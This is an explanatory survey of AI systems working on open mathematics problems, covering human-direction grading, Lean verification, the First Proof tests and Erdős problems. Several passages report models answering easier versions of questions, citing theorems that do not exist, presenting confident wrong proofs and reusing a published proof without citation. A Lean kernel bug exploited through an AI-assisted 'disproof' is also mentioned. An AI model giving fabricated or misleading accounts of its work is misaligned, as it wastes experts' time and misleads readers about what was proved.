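# How much human direction AI models need on open mathematics problems, and how it scales with compute and mathematicians

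## Kinds of human direction and how they are graded

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question for which nobody has published a proof or a refutation. Mathematicians collect such questions in papers, books and online databases. In a database, "open" often means only that the curator knows of no answer, and an old paper may contain one that went unnoticed. Since late 2025, large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text, which answer written requests) have settled a growing number of these problems. Accounts differ on what people contributed, including who chose the question, who had the idea, how often someone stepped in, and how many attempts failed before one worked.

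The amount of human direction a model needs changes what its success means. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes the usual claim about AI as a template with unspecified terms: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. If a model needs only the problem statement and a few hundred dollars of computing, the ability belongs to the model, and anyone who can pay can use it. If it needs an expert to notice when a proof goes wrong, the theorem is evidence about the model and the expert together, and few people can repeat the result. A success rate of one problem in five hundred also gives a mathematician little information about whether the model can solve a particular problem, however good that one proof is.

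### Runs, agents, harnesses and compute

A run is one attempt by a model at a problem, from the prompt (the text a person gives it) to the final answer. An agent is a model that works through many steps and uses tools. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, uses coding agents, which read and edit files, execute commands and react to the results. Its longest session lasted over twenty hours without human intervention. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) defines a harness as software that guides a model, for instance by giving it further prompts, data or tools based on its earlier output.

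Google DeepMind's Aletheia runs the company's Gemini Deep Think model in a fairly simple harness. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that writes a candidate proof, a verifier that looks for flaws and a reviser that repairs them, repeating until the verifier approves or the attempts reach a preset limit. The separate verifier helps because the model can recognise flaws in a finished text that it missed while writing. It also allows the system to return no solution. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

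Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a problem. People often count it in tokens, the units of text, each roughly a short word, by which providers charge. It can be used for longer reasoning, several approaches in parallel or more runs. To measure its effect, Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think once per problem at each level of compute, so that nobody could pick out a lucky run. Accuracy on olympiad problems rose substantially as compute grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. On the PhD-level exercises it levelled off at a much lower accuracy. Aletheia did better than Deep Think at similar compute with the same underlying model, so the harness helped in a way that extra compute alone did not.

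### Five kinds of human direction

An invented project helps distinguish the human contributions. It treats a textbook fact about card shuffling as if nobody had proved it yet. A mathematician, Vera, takes a deck of n cards, where n is even, cuts it exactly in half and interleaves the halves so that the old top card ends up second. She wonders how many times she must do this before the deck returns to its original order.

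She first asks whether the deck always returns to its original order. That question is trivial, because repeating any fixed rearrangement enough times restores the deck. So she asks instead whether the deck returns within n shuffles. This is problem choice, which means deciding which question to give the model and how to word it precisely. The wording matters because, as Feng and colleagues found, Aletheia tended to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way was easiest to answer, even where an expert would see that nobody had meant it that way.

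Vera then adds a hint. If the positions are numbered from 1 to n, each shuffle moves the card at position i to the position given by the remainder of 2i after division by n + 1. The deck is therefore back in order as soon as a power of 2 leaves remainder 1 when divided by n + 1. The hint is a supplied idea, and in this case it gives most of the proof.

The model replies with an argument from Fermat's little theorem, which works only when n + 1 is prime. That covers a 52-card deck, since 53 is prime, but not a deck of eight. Vera asks, "What about eight cards?", and the model switches to Euler's theorem, which covers every even n. Her question and a bare "keep going" both count as steering, but her question contributes much more because it points to the error, while a ten-line script could send "keep going".

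Suppose also that Vera had started twenty runs and only this one looked promising. Picking it out is selection, which takes little skill if the model reports failure in the other nineteen, but a lot if it confidently presents wrong proofs. The last step is checking, in which Vera and a colleague read the argument line by line, or have software verify it, and make sure it answers the question she asked.

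In a second version of the project, Vera gives the model the sharpened question with no hint, sends no replies, and finds a full proof among the twenty outputs. "The AI did it alone" is now true of the ideas and the steering, but people still chose the problem, selected the proof and checked it. If a harness has a verifier that rejects the nineteen failures, the claim is also true of selection. People wrote that harness, but if they wrote it once for all problems, it seems fair not to count it as direction on this one. A harness built for a single conjecture, however, can contain supplied ideas.

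### What a Lean check establishes

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in it, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. Lean checks only whether a theorem has a valid proof, which its official manual distinguishes from what the theorem means.

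In Vera's project, a Lean version that left out "within n shuffles" would pass the check but prove only something trivial. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures written in Lean, calls a formal statement that does not capture the intended one a misformalization. It sorts these by cause: the translator got a clear sentence wrong, the sentence lacked detail, or the source did not say what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, resolved a formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems that was weaker than what Erdős had in mind. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared.

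Bugs are a smaller but real worry. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and the tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and, in its strictest mode, passes several independently written kernels. The release notes of Lean 4.32.2, dated 28 July 2026, describe a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove any statement, even when comparator was used. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug was discovered through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. The developers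 pushed a fix one hour after they received the report.

Boldt, who knew of the bug, still wants every mathematician who reports a model's proof to formalize it, because a formal proof is much more likely to be correct than a long and novel informal one. That seems right. A Lean check is very strong evidence about the formal statement, though a person still has to read that statement. The check doesn't show who had the idea or whether the result is new.

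### The Aletheia levels, and one result graded by them

Feng and colleagues propose grading AI-assisted results on two scales, by analogy with the levels used for self-driving cars. The autonomy scale has three grades. H, "primarily human", covers work in which the model's part was minor or auxiliary. C, for collaboration, means the human and the model each contributed something essential. A, "essentially autonomous", means the model generated the core mathematical content without essential human intervention. If talking to a model leads a mathematician to the key idea but the model makes no mathematical contribution, the grade is H, even if the research would not have happened otherwise.

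The other scale runs from 0 to 4 and rates the result regardless of who produced it. Level 0 results are suitable for an olympiad or a student exercise, and level 1 results are new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 results are publishable in a respectable journal. This level is deliberately very wide to avoid ranking ordinary human papers against each other. Level 3 is for major advances of the kind published in the top five general journals, and level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. By August, Boldt could list model-produced solutions to the unit distance, cycle double cover and Jacobian conjectures, all well-known problems.

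Their example of an A2 result is a paper by Tony Feng on eigenweights, constants that govern a formula in arithmetic geometry. Feng and two co-authors had calculated some examples in earlier work but did not know how to find all of them in closed form. An internal benchmark included one family whose answer they knew. No model could solve it at first, but models made progress as compute increased, and one eventually found the answer. The team then gave Aletheia the general question.

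Feng and colleagues document such work with a "human-AI interaction card", a short table that lists in order what the people asked and what the model returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The three human entries on the eigenweights card are requests for the eigenweights for groups of type A, then type C, then type D. Aletheia returned a fully correct solution to each. Deep Think, which uses the same underlying model without Aletheia's harness, failed on all three prompts.

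The card supports the grade on supplied ideas and steering, since none of the three entries contains a hint or a correction. Humans chose the problem. Feng and his co-authors had come upon the question in their own research, and the team turned to it after a model had solved a special case. There was also selection, because the paper grew out of a wider benchmarking effort in which the models made no autonomous progress on most problems. Human authors wrote the final text and took responsibility for its correctness. None of this makes the A wrong, but it covers only two of the five kinds of direction, and a reader who knows only the grade could easily assume it covers all five.

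In one C2 result, by contrast, Aletheia provided what in Vera's terms is the hint. For a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo on counting certain arrangements in networks, it produced an outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas, and the two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs.

### Grading the way of working, or each stage

Zimmer and colleagues also have levels, but theirs describe how a researcher works rather than what came out.

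| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Consultant | Answers specific questions in a chat | Asks and evaluates |
| 2 | Typist | Writes code or text but does not run it | Thinks, reviews, decides |
| 3 | Collaborator | Carries out a described task and iterates on it | Reviews each output, assigns the next task |
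| 4 | Research Associate | Follows a research plan for hours or days | Steers and audits |

One project can use several of these levels at once, and there is no scale for novelty. The ranking can also differ from Aletheia's. At level 4, the most autonomous, the researcher begins by supplying a question, the tools, and any prior work, which may include intuitions, failed strategies and partial results, so a resulting theorem might get only a C on Aletheia's scale. The eigenweights project looked like level 1, with a person typing questions and reading answers, but got an A.

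In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) replace a single grade with separate ratings for who formulated the problem, how the model took part in the solution, who verified the reasoning, what certifies any numerical computation, and who wrote the exposition. They advise against stating a percentage split between human and machine, because time spent, length of text and originality would all give different numbers. Their scheme comes closest to the five kinds of direction used here, although its category for an interactive solution combines supplied ideas, steering and selection.

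### Why the record is usually incomplete

Tian and Narayanan applied their scheme to 24 recent results in information theory. They judged that humans had formulated the problem in every case. For 11 results, they could not tell from the public description how the model had taken part in the solution, and for nine they could not assign a level of verification to the reasoning.

Other fields have the same gaps. Tao describes severe reporting bias, in which people announce successes but not failures, and often omit the number of attempts, the human scaffolding and the compute. Readers can't calculate a success rate from a list of solved problems without knowing how many problems were attempted. Boldt complains that reports often leave out the prompt, the harness and the exact model version, sometimes calling the model only an "internal model". He fears that prompting could become a secret art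 known to insiders.

Incentives lead people both to overstate and to understate how much AI models contribute. AI companies have reason to exaggerate, and Feng and colleagues, who work for one, add that mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating a model's role in their own papers. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of model-generated proofs in the theory of Banach spaces, raises the concern that if AI assistance lowers the professional value of a result, researchers may be reluctant to use models on their best ideas, and disclosure becomes delicate, especially for people early in their careers.

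Several groups have proposed remedies. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls for papers to include a section on the tools and computing resources used. The more demanding checklist in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) covers the targets attempted, the failed or excluded branches, the denominator of any success rate, and the human interventions and selection decisions. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a dialog report, which is similar to the interaction card but longer. It lists human and AI contributions in two columns and quotes the decisive exchange for each.

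Even a complete log would not show which ideas reached the model through its training data. When Aletheia solved a problem whose solution turned out to be in the literature already, Feng and colleagues searched its reasoning logs for signs that it had copied the answer and found none. They concede that the model could still have absorbed the solution during training, directly or through an intermediate source, and they call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". In that case a person supplied the idea, perhaps decades earlier, and both the model's user and its developer may be unable to tell.

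## First Proof: research problems set with human help forbidden

A test can avoid some of these doubts by using questions whose answers have never been online. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started such a test, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They published ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already answered with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the answers encrypted and released the key about a week later. Most of the questions came from lemmas, which are intermediate results used in a longer proof, and many would be too minor to publish alone. A model had no published proof to copy, though these were not open problems in the usual sense, because the person who set each one knew the answer.

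The organisers wanted to know how AI systems perform "without an expert in the loop". In the first batch, participants ran their own systems, so the organisers could only ask them to work without expert help. The organisers also requested complete transcripts, but enforced no rules and graded nothing. Starting with the second batch, in June, they ran every system themselves.

### February: two problems for public models, five or six for internal ones

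On 4 and 5 February the organisers gave the questions to two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They used two fixed prompts, one of which discouraged web search, and sent no follow-up messages. Each question's author then commented on the best attempt. Only the attempts at questions 9 and 10 were essentially right. Tamara Kolda, who set question 10, found that the model's method for a large numerical problem was faster than her own, though she traced its main idea to an existing paper that the model had not cited. On question 9, other runs wrongly reached the opposite conclusion, so a user who didn't know the answer would have had to work out which run was right.

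In several failures, the models answered an easier question than the one posed, as Feng and colleagues had seen Aletheia do. Question 2 required a single function that works for every member of a family, but in some attempts the models built a different function for each member, which mathematicians already knew how to do. Question 3 required a random process that has a given long-run behaviour but whose rules don't use the formula for that behaviour. The models offered a standard recipe that uses it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not on the First Proof team, told Scientific American that he had expected two or three unambiguously correct solutions from public models.

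AI companies did better with systems that the public could not use. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports about five correct solutions from OpenAI and six from Google's Aletheia that a majority of assessors accepted. Outside groups also tried the problems, but nobody graded the entries, so they have no proper score. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where one of the organisers works, says that AI systems together solved at least six of the problems.

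OpenAI's own account, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), rates its attempts at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as very likely correct. The company had also believed its proof of problem 2, and withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. It describes the human supervision as "limited" and lists what its staff did:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
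- For some attempts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it.
- They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

The strategies came from the model's own earlier runs, so nobody supplied an idea in the plain sense. But someone had to judge which strategies to try again, and that judgment can help a lot on a research problem. The requests for clarification are also hard to classify. OpenAI says they were meant to make the reasoning easier to verify, but a model that expands a step an expert found unclear may also repair a gap in it. OpenAI added an appendix to its preprint with prompts meant to simulate these exchanges, which is less informative than the complete transcripts the organisers had asked for.

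Google's entry contained two proofs for problem 7, which concerns the symmetries of certain high-dimensional spaces. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats one as valid and the other as invalid because of a well-hidden but fatal error. Anyone given both proofs would still have needed an expert to tell them which to trust.

### June: the organisers run the systems

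*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tightened nearly every part of the procedure. New contributors supplied ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Entrants had to submit code that called publicly available models and let First Proof publish the code, outputs and logs. Each system received the ten problems and had 24 hours, with no token limit, to return one answer to each without further interaction. First Proof ran each system on a fresh cloud machine that it controlled, so nobody could steer a run or pick the best of several.

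Thirty specialists graded the answers, most of them meeting in person at Harvard. Two or three read each submission without knowing which system had produced it, and the organisers turned their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The line between minor and major revisions was a practical one. If a referee would trust a competent specialist to fix the error without anyone reviewing the fix, the revisions were minor. Correct mathematics could not fall below minor revisions, however bad the writing or the citations. Counting the top two verdicts as passes gives these results:

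| System | Main model | Passed | Of which flawless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | The model alone, one prompt per problem | 5 | 2 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. Technical failures affected two of the scores. ProofCouncil returned nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept producing errors, and the organisers think it plausible that it would otherwise have solved the problem, as ChatGPT alone did. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or similar faults corrupted at least four of its calls.

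UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed four of those five, plus problems 3 and 5, which ChatGPT alone had failed. Most of its spending went on the hard problems. The four that ChatGPT also passed cost less than $90 each, while problem 3 cost $712 and a failed attempt at problem 4 cost $951. The ProofCouncil team reports in its paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), that it did not try to keep the cost down and expects that a more efficient configuration could achieve similar results for less.

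Problem 5 best shows what a harness can add. The question is whether a heat equation with random noise, and an extra push wherever the solution touches zero, can have more than one statistical equilibrium. The three contributors had needed four to five weeks and a combination of specialties to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil proved this by a new route for $313, with a somewhat stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT on its own also claimed a complete proof, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a negligible set. The organisers thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

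ProofCouncil passed problem 3 with only a partial answer. The problem is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality about weighted coin flips always holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had settled it for extremely small probabilities by noticing a link to an old conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that link but proved the inequality for some other values and found counterexamples for a range of larger ones. The referees accepted these results as correct and new.

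### What the referees found wrong

Many wrong answers covered the routine parts of a proof in great detail but contained little detail on the hard step, often citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claimed result. The worst case was problem 4, an inequality in geometry that Larry Guth had proved as a postdoc. ChatGPT cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that does not appear there. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and ChatGPT deduced its answer from it in a few lines. Momus tried to prove false statements on problems 1 and 8, and on problem 10 it used an invented definition.

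Some failed answers were more honest, including ProofCouncil's on problem 4, which made real progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. Such an answer takes up much less of a reader's time than a confident wrong proof, although both were rejected.

Three systems passed Problem 2 without human help during their runs, but their main idea came from a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who set the problem. Several years earlier, Schwartz had proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band (a loop with a half twist), which settled a conjecture from 1977. His problem for First Proof replaces paper, which can't stretch, with triangles that stretch and shrink in prescribed ways. He thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years. All three systems translated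 his proof to the new setting. Parts of ProofCouncil's answer followed his paper line by line, with the same labels B, T, D and H, but didn't cite it.

### October: longer proofs and a penalty for wrong answers

First Proof (2026) announced a third set of results on 14 October. The organisers again ran the systems for up to 24 hours with no human input, this time on problems with proofs of at most twelve pages. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. A wrong proof could lose points, to account for the time people spend reading it, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero.

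ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the organisers tested directly, solved seven for $36. A harness called MerLean solved four. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3 (anyone can download and run it), spent about $2,000 and solved none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

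First Proof reports that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June. The recorded verdicts show a rise from six to nine, so "two more" seems to count the June problem it lost to server errors as solved. The batches had different problems and scoring, and *From Solvers to Research*, a survey (nine of its authors worked on the UCLA harness), advises against pooling them into a single success rate.

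Ansatz, another harness, described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, later also solved nine of the October problems. A second language model graded that run by comparing its results with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. The evidence is therefore much weaker than for ProofCouncil's nine solutions, which human referees read.

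### Better models, more compute or more help

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the companies' internal efforts in February solved five or six problems, while their public models solved two. The companies had newer models, could use more compute and, at least in OpenAI's case, had people helping.

OpenAI's account gives some support to the first explanation. The model was still in training that week. According to the researcher James Lee, it solved problems 9 and 10 at the start, the same two that public models had solved, and at least three more as training went on. But over the same days, staff could tell later versions which earlier strategies to retry, so the improvement Lee describes reflects both a better model and better-informed prompts.

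The later batches separate the two. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five problems in June and GPT-6 Astra solved seven in October, each with no human replies. Several other models, including versions of GPT-5.5, had solved none of the ten June problems in the contributors' preliminary tests. The maximum proof length had also grown from five pages to twelve. Even allowing for the different problems, the rise from two to seven is hard to explain without better models. Less than four months after OpenAI's February result, a public model reached a similar score without human help.

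Compute seems to matter less, and its effect depends heavily on the harness. In June ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT alone had failed, but server errors on problem 6 left it only one ahead. In October it finished two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at about 52 times the cost. Some of the October gain may come from its choice of models, since First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists that it also called GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google. UCLA's harness gained nothing, and MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, did worse than that model alone. On this evidence, a good harness with a large budget adds one or two solved problems in ten, which would account for part of the February gap but probably not all of it. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's post doesn't state how much compute it used.

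Human help is the hardest factor to measure. Abouzaid and colleagues expected in February that they could get better answers from public models by replying to them, but chose not to try because they wanted a clear protocol. The February comparison is therefore between single prompts and several days of retries and human selection, and that difference must account for some of the gap. Finding out how much would require running OpenAI's internal model on the same ten questions with one prompt each, and no such result seems to exist. Better models look like the largest factor, with retries and selection adding an unknown amount. The June and October batches can't be used to measure the gap again, because their rules exclude models that the public cannot use.

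### What the rules leave to people

The June and October rules barred human steering, selection and ideas during a run, so a passing answer has a strong claim to an A for autonomy on the Aletheia scale. People still did all the checking, which took about thirty specialists each time.

People also chose the problems, and that choice helped the models more than it does for most open problems. Every contributor knew that the question had an answer and that a proof of limited length existed. Some problem statements included the answer. Schwartz's asked for a proof that √3 is the right number, so the solver didn't have to find the number or wonder whether the claim was true. In February, even the prompt stated that the question had an answer. Someone who gives a model an open problem can't offer any of these assurances, and the model may fail because the statement is false or because every proof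 is hundreds of pages long.

Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they test only the last and best-defined stage of research. In their view, most of the important work is finding the right question and building a framework for answering it. They also report that identifying the lemmas as crucial steps in larger works took significant effort.

The filtering also makes it hard to generalise the scores to other lemmas. The organisers wanted problems that a model could understand but could not solve by a standard approach or find in the literature, and in June they discarded two candidates after preliminary tests led to existing results. The score of five out of ten therefore comes from problems that somewhat weaker models had already failed to solve, and the rate on ordinary lemmas could well be higher.

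The time people had spent on a problem also didn't predict whether the models would solve it. Problem 6 in June, a statement about lattices built from trees, came out of four to five months of serious effort by Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, and ChatGPT proved it for $11. All four systems failed on problem 4, which Guth estimates took him about two weeks, at a third of his working time.

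## Erdős problems: working through a list, and the unit distance problem

Unlike First Proof's questions, Paul Erdős's problems aren't guaranteed to have short answers. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, often with a cash prize. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, put a couple of hundred of these questions on a website. By August 2026 his list had 652 open problems and 565 solved ones.

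Bloom has already done most of the problem selection for anyone who runs a model on the list. Erdős stated some questions vaguely, and Bloom decided on the most sensible version of each. A script can therefore send hundreds of statements to a model without anyone considering each one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* adds that most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other fields. The problems also range from forgotten puzzles to famous conjectures, so even a fairly weak model may solve a few.

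### Literature finds and early trials in 2025

On this site, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). In October 2025, Kevin Weil and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. After Bloom and other experts pointed out that people had already solved the ten problems, Bubeck backed away from the claim and deleted his post, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. GPT-5 had found the papers containing those solutions, which helped Bloom correct his list, but it had not produced any of the mathematics.

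The same mistake happened at Christmas. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2, and Barreto announced a solution to problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

Price and Barreto also helped GPT-5.2 through the wording of their prompts. Quanta Magazine reports that the model made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem seem easier than it was. Price also pasted each solution into a fresh chat, asked for a check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable, a process that a harness automates. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, so he and Barreto had to find mathematicians willing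 to do it.

In a simpler trial in 2025, Václav Rozhoň gave GPT-5 about 50 open problems, not specifically from Bloom's list. Each prompt contained only the problem statement and at most a generic line telling the model to act as a research mathematician. He got "a few" results that he considered nontrivial, but he gave no exact count, so a precise success rate can't be calculated. He published two of them. The first concerns tilings of the plane by polygons. A recent paper had proved that every such tiling splits into finitely many periodic pieces, and GPT-5 found one that is not periodic as a whole. The second concerns a theorem that, for two functions, guarantees a division of a set into 2n + 1 parts with a certain property. The open question was whether 2n + 1 parts are still enough for k functions, and GPT-5 constructed an example that needs at least kn.

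Rozhoň wrote that AI generated everything in the two solutions except the problem statements, including the write-up. He wrote that the questions could "only barely" count as open. One came from a booklet of problems for a combinatorics retreat and the other from a private conversation. He was certain that the people who asked them would have solved them with more time.

### Seven hundred problems and four new solutions

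From 2 to 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. On Terence Tao's advice, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published the count at each stage in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The percentages in this table are calculated from those counts.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all 700 |
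|---|---|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | | 100% |
| Answers that passed its automatic verifier | 212 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 94.3% | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 30.8% | 0.6% |

The verifier spared people from looking at 488 problems, but 137 of the 200 graded answers were still fundamentally wrong. Aletheia did far better on PhD-level exercises, so a verifier that works well on exercises can be unreliable on research problems. The team could not have graded an answer to every problem, so it is unclear how many correct answers the verifier rejected.

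Another 50 answers were valid proofs of something other than what Erdős had intended. Some of the listed statements contained errors that made them too easy. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one. Nobody had given it the conventions that Bloom explains on his site, so better prompts might have prevented some of these mistakes.

Nine of the 13 remaining answers were to problems already solved in the literature. Aletheia cited the earlier work for five of them. For the other four, it produced its own argument, and people later found a published one. Problem 397 was almost identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the school mathematics olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question from Erdős.

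That leaves four new results, two of which settle only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues grade all four as essentially autonomous, but rate three at level 0 for novelty and the fourth, on problem 1051, at level 1. They think the right expert could easily have obtained any of them except perhaps the result on 1051.

### Where the human work went

People did a great deal of selecting and checking, but they supplied no ideas and no steering. The first readers, mostly not experts in the relevant fields, worked quickly and accepted that some of their judgments would be wrong. They cut the 212 answers to 27, which specialists then examined closely. Since 63 answers were technically correct, the first readers must have set aside at least 36 correct proofs, presumably because most of those proofs answered a misreading of the question. People sorted through 53 candidate answers for each new result.

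After the proofs had passed, the longest and hardest step was finding out whether anyone had already published the solution and whether the question was the one Erdős meant. At one point the team counted nine new autonomous solutions, but the number fell to four as team members and outside experts found earlier work. None was dropped because of a mathematical error. The survey *From Solvers to Research* still gives an older split of five new solutions and eight from the literature. It also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody has confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

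Problem 75 shows how much work it can take to establish a problem's intended meaning. It asks about an infinite graph (a network of points and links) that needs uncountably many colours. Bloom's site had copied the statement accurately from a paper by Erdős, and Aletheia answered it correctly using a 2020 theorem. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper by leaving out a condition on the number of points.

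Mathematicians sometimes disagreed even about whether a proof was correct. Five of them graded Aletheia's original proof of problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth objected to a step justified only by "standard comparison theorems", and the five still disagreed after a debate. The published version uses the output of a different run.

A Lean proof would have settled that dispute, but not the questions of novelty and meaning. In May 2026 another DeepMind team ran an agent on 353 Erdős statements already written in Lean and reported resolving nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from seven problems, because the collection includes parts and variants, and that only four of the seven were unambiguously settled.

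### The unit distance problem

None of these results would have attracted much notice if a person had found them. The problem that OpenAI's model solved in May 2026 is one of the best known in combinatorics. In 1946 Erdős asked for the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, and finer grids can give more. With spacing 1/√65, a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at distance 1, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways to reach about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs is eventually less than n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts agreed.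 The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system, with no scaffolding for searching through proof strategies, that staff were testing on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the full prompt, which an AI system wrote. The prompt defines the problem, states what a proof and a disproof would each have to establish, and rules out partial progress as an answer. It contains no strategy, lemma or reference.

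The wording may still have helped a little, because it treats a disproof as an equal option. Timothy Gowers, one of nine mathematicians who wrote a companion paper, had thought about the problem and says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

### How the construction works

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into a pair of Gaussian integer factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying together one factor from each of several such pairs gives a Gaussian integer, and different choices of factors give different Gaussian integers of the same length. These are the steps from a grid point to its neighbours. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes.

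The model's proof instead fixes a list of t primes and uses a sequence of number systems, called number fields, whose size, measured by a number f, grows without limit.

1. In each field, every prime on the list splits into f pairs of factors, so there are tf pairs and 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each.
2. Many of these choices don't correspond to an actual number in the field. The loss is at most a factor of H^f, for some constant H. With enough primes, 2^t is larger than H, and at least e^(γf) numbers of length 1 remain, where γ = t log 2 − log H is positive.
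3. These numbers serve as steps between the points of a regular grid in a high-dimensional space. The proof cuts out a bounded region of this grid and projects it onto the plane. Each step still has length 1, and no two points land in the same place.
4. The region contains n points, where n is at most e^(Bf) for a constant B, and there are at least ½n·e^(γf/2) pairs at distance 1.

In the last step, both quantities grow exponentially with f, so the average number of neighbours is at least a fixed power of n. The total number of unit distances therefore exceeds n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ > 0, which Erdős thought impossible. The proof also has to show that a suitable sequence of fields exists with the same H throughout, and it does this with class field towers, a tool algebraic number theorists have had since the 1960s.

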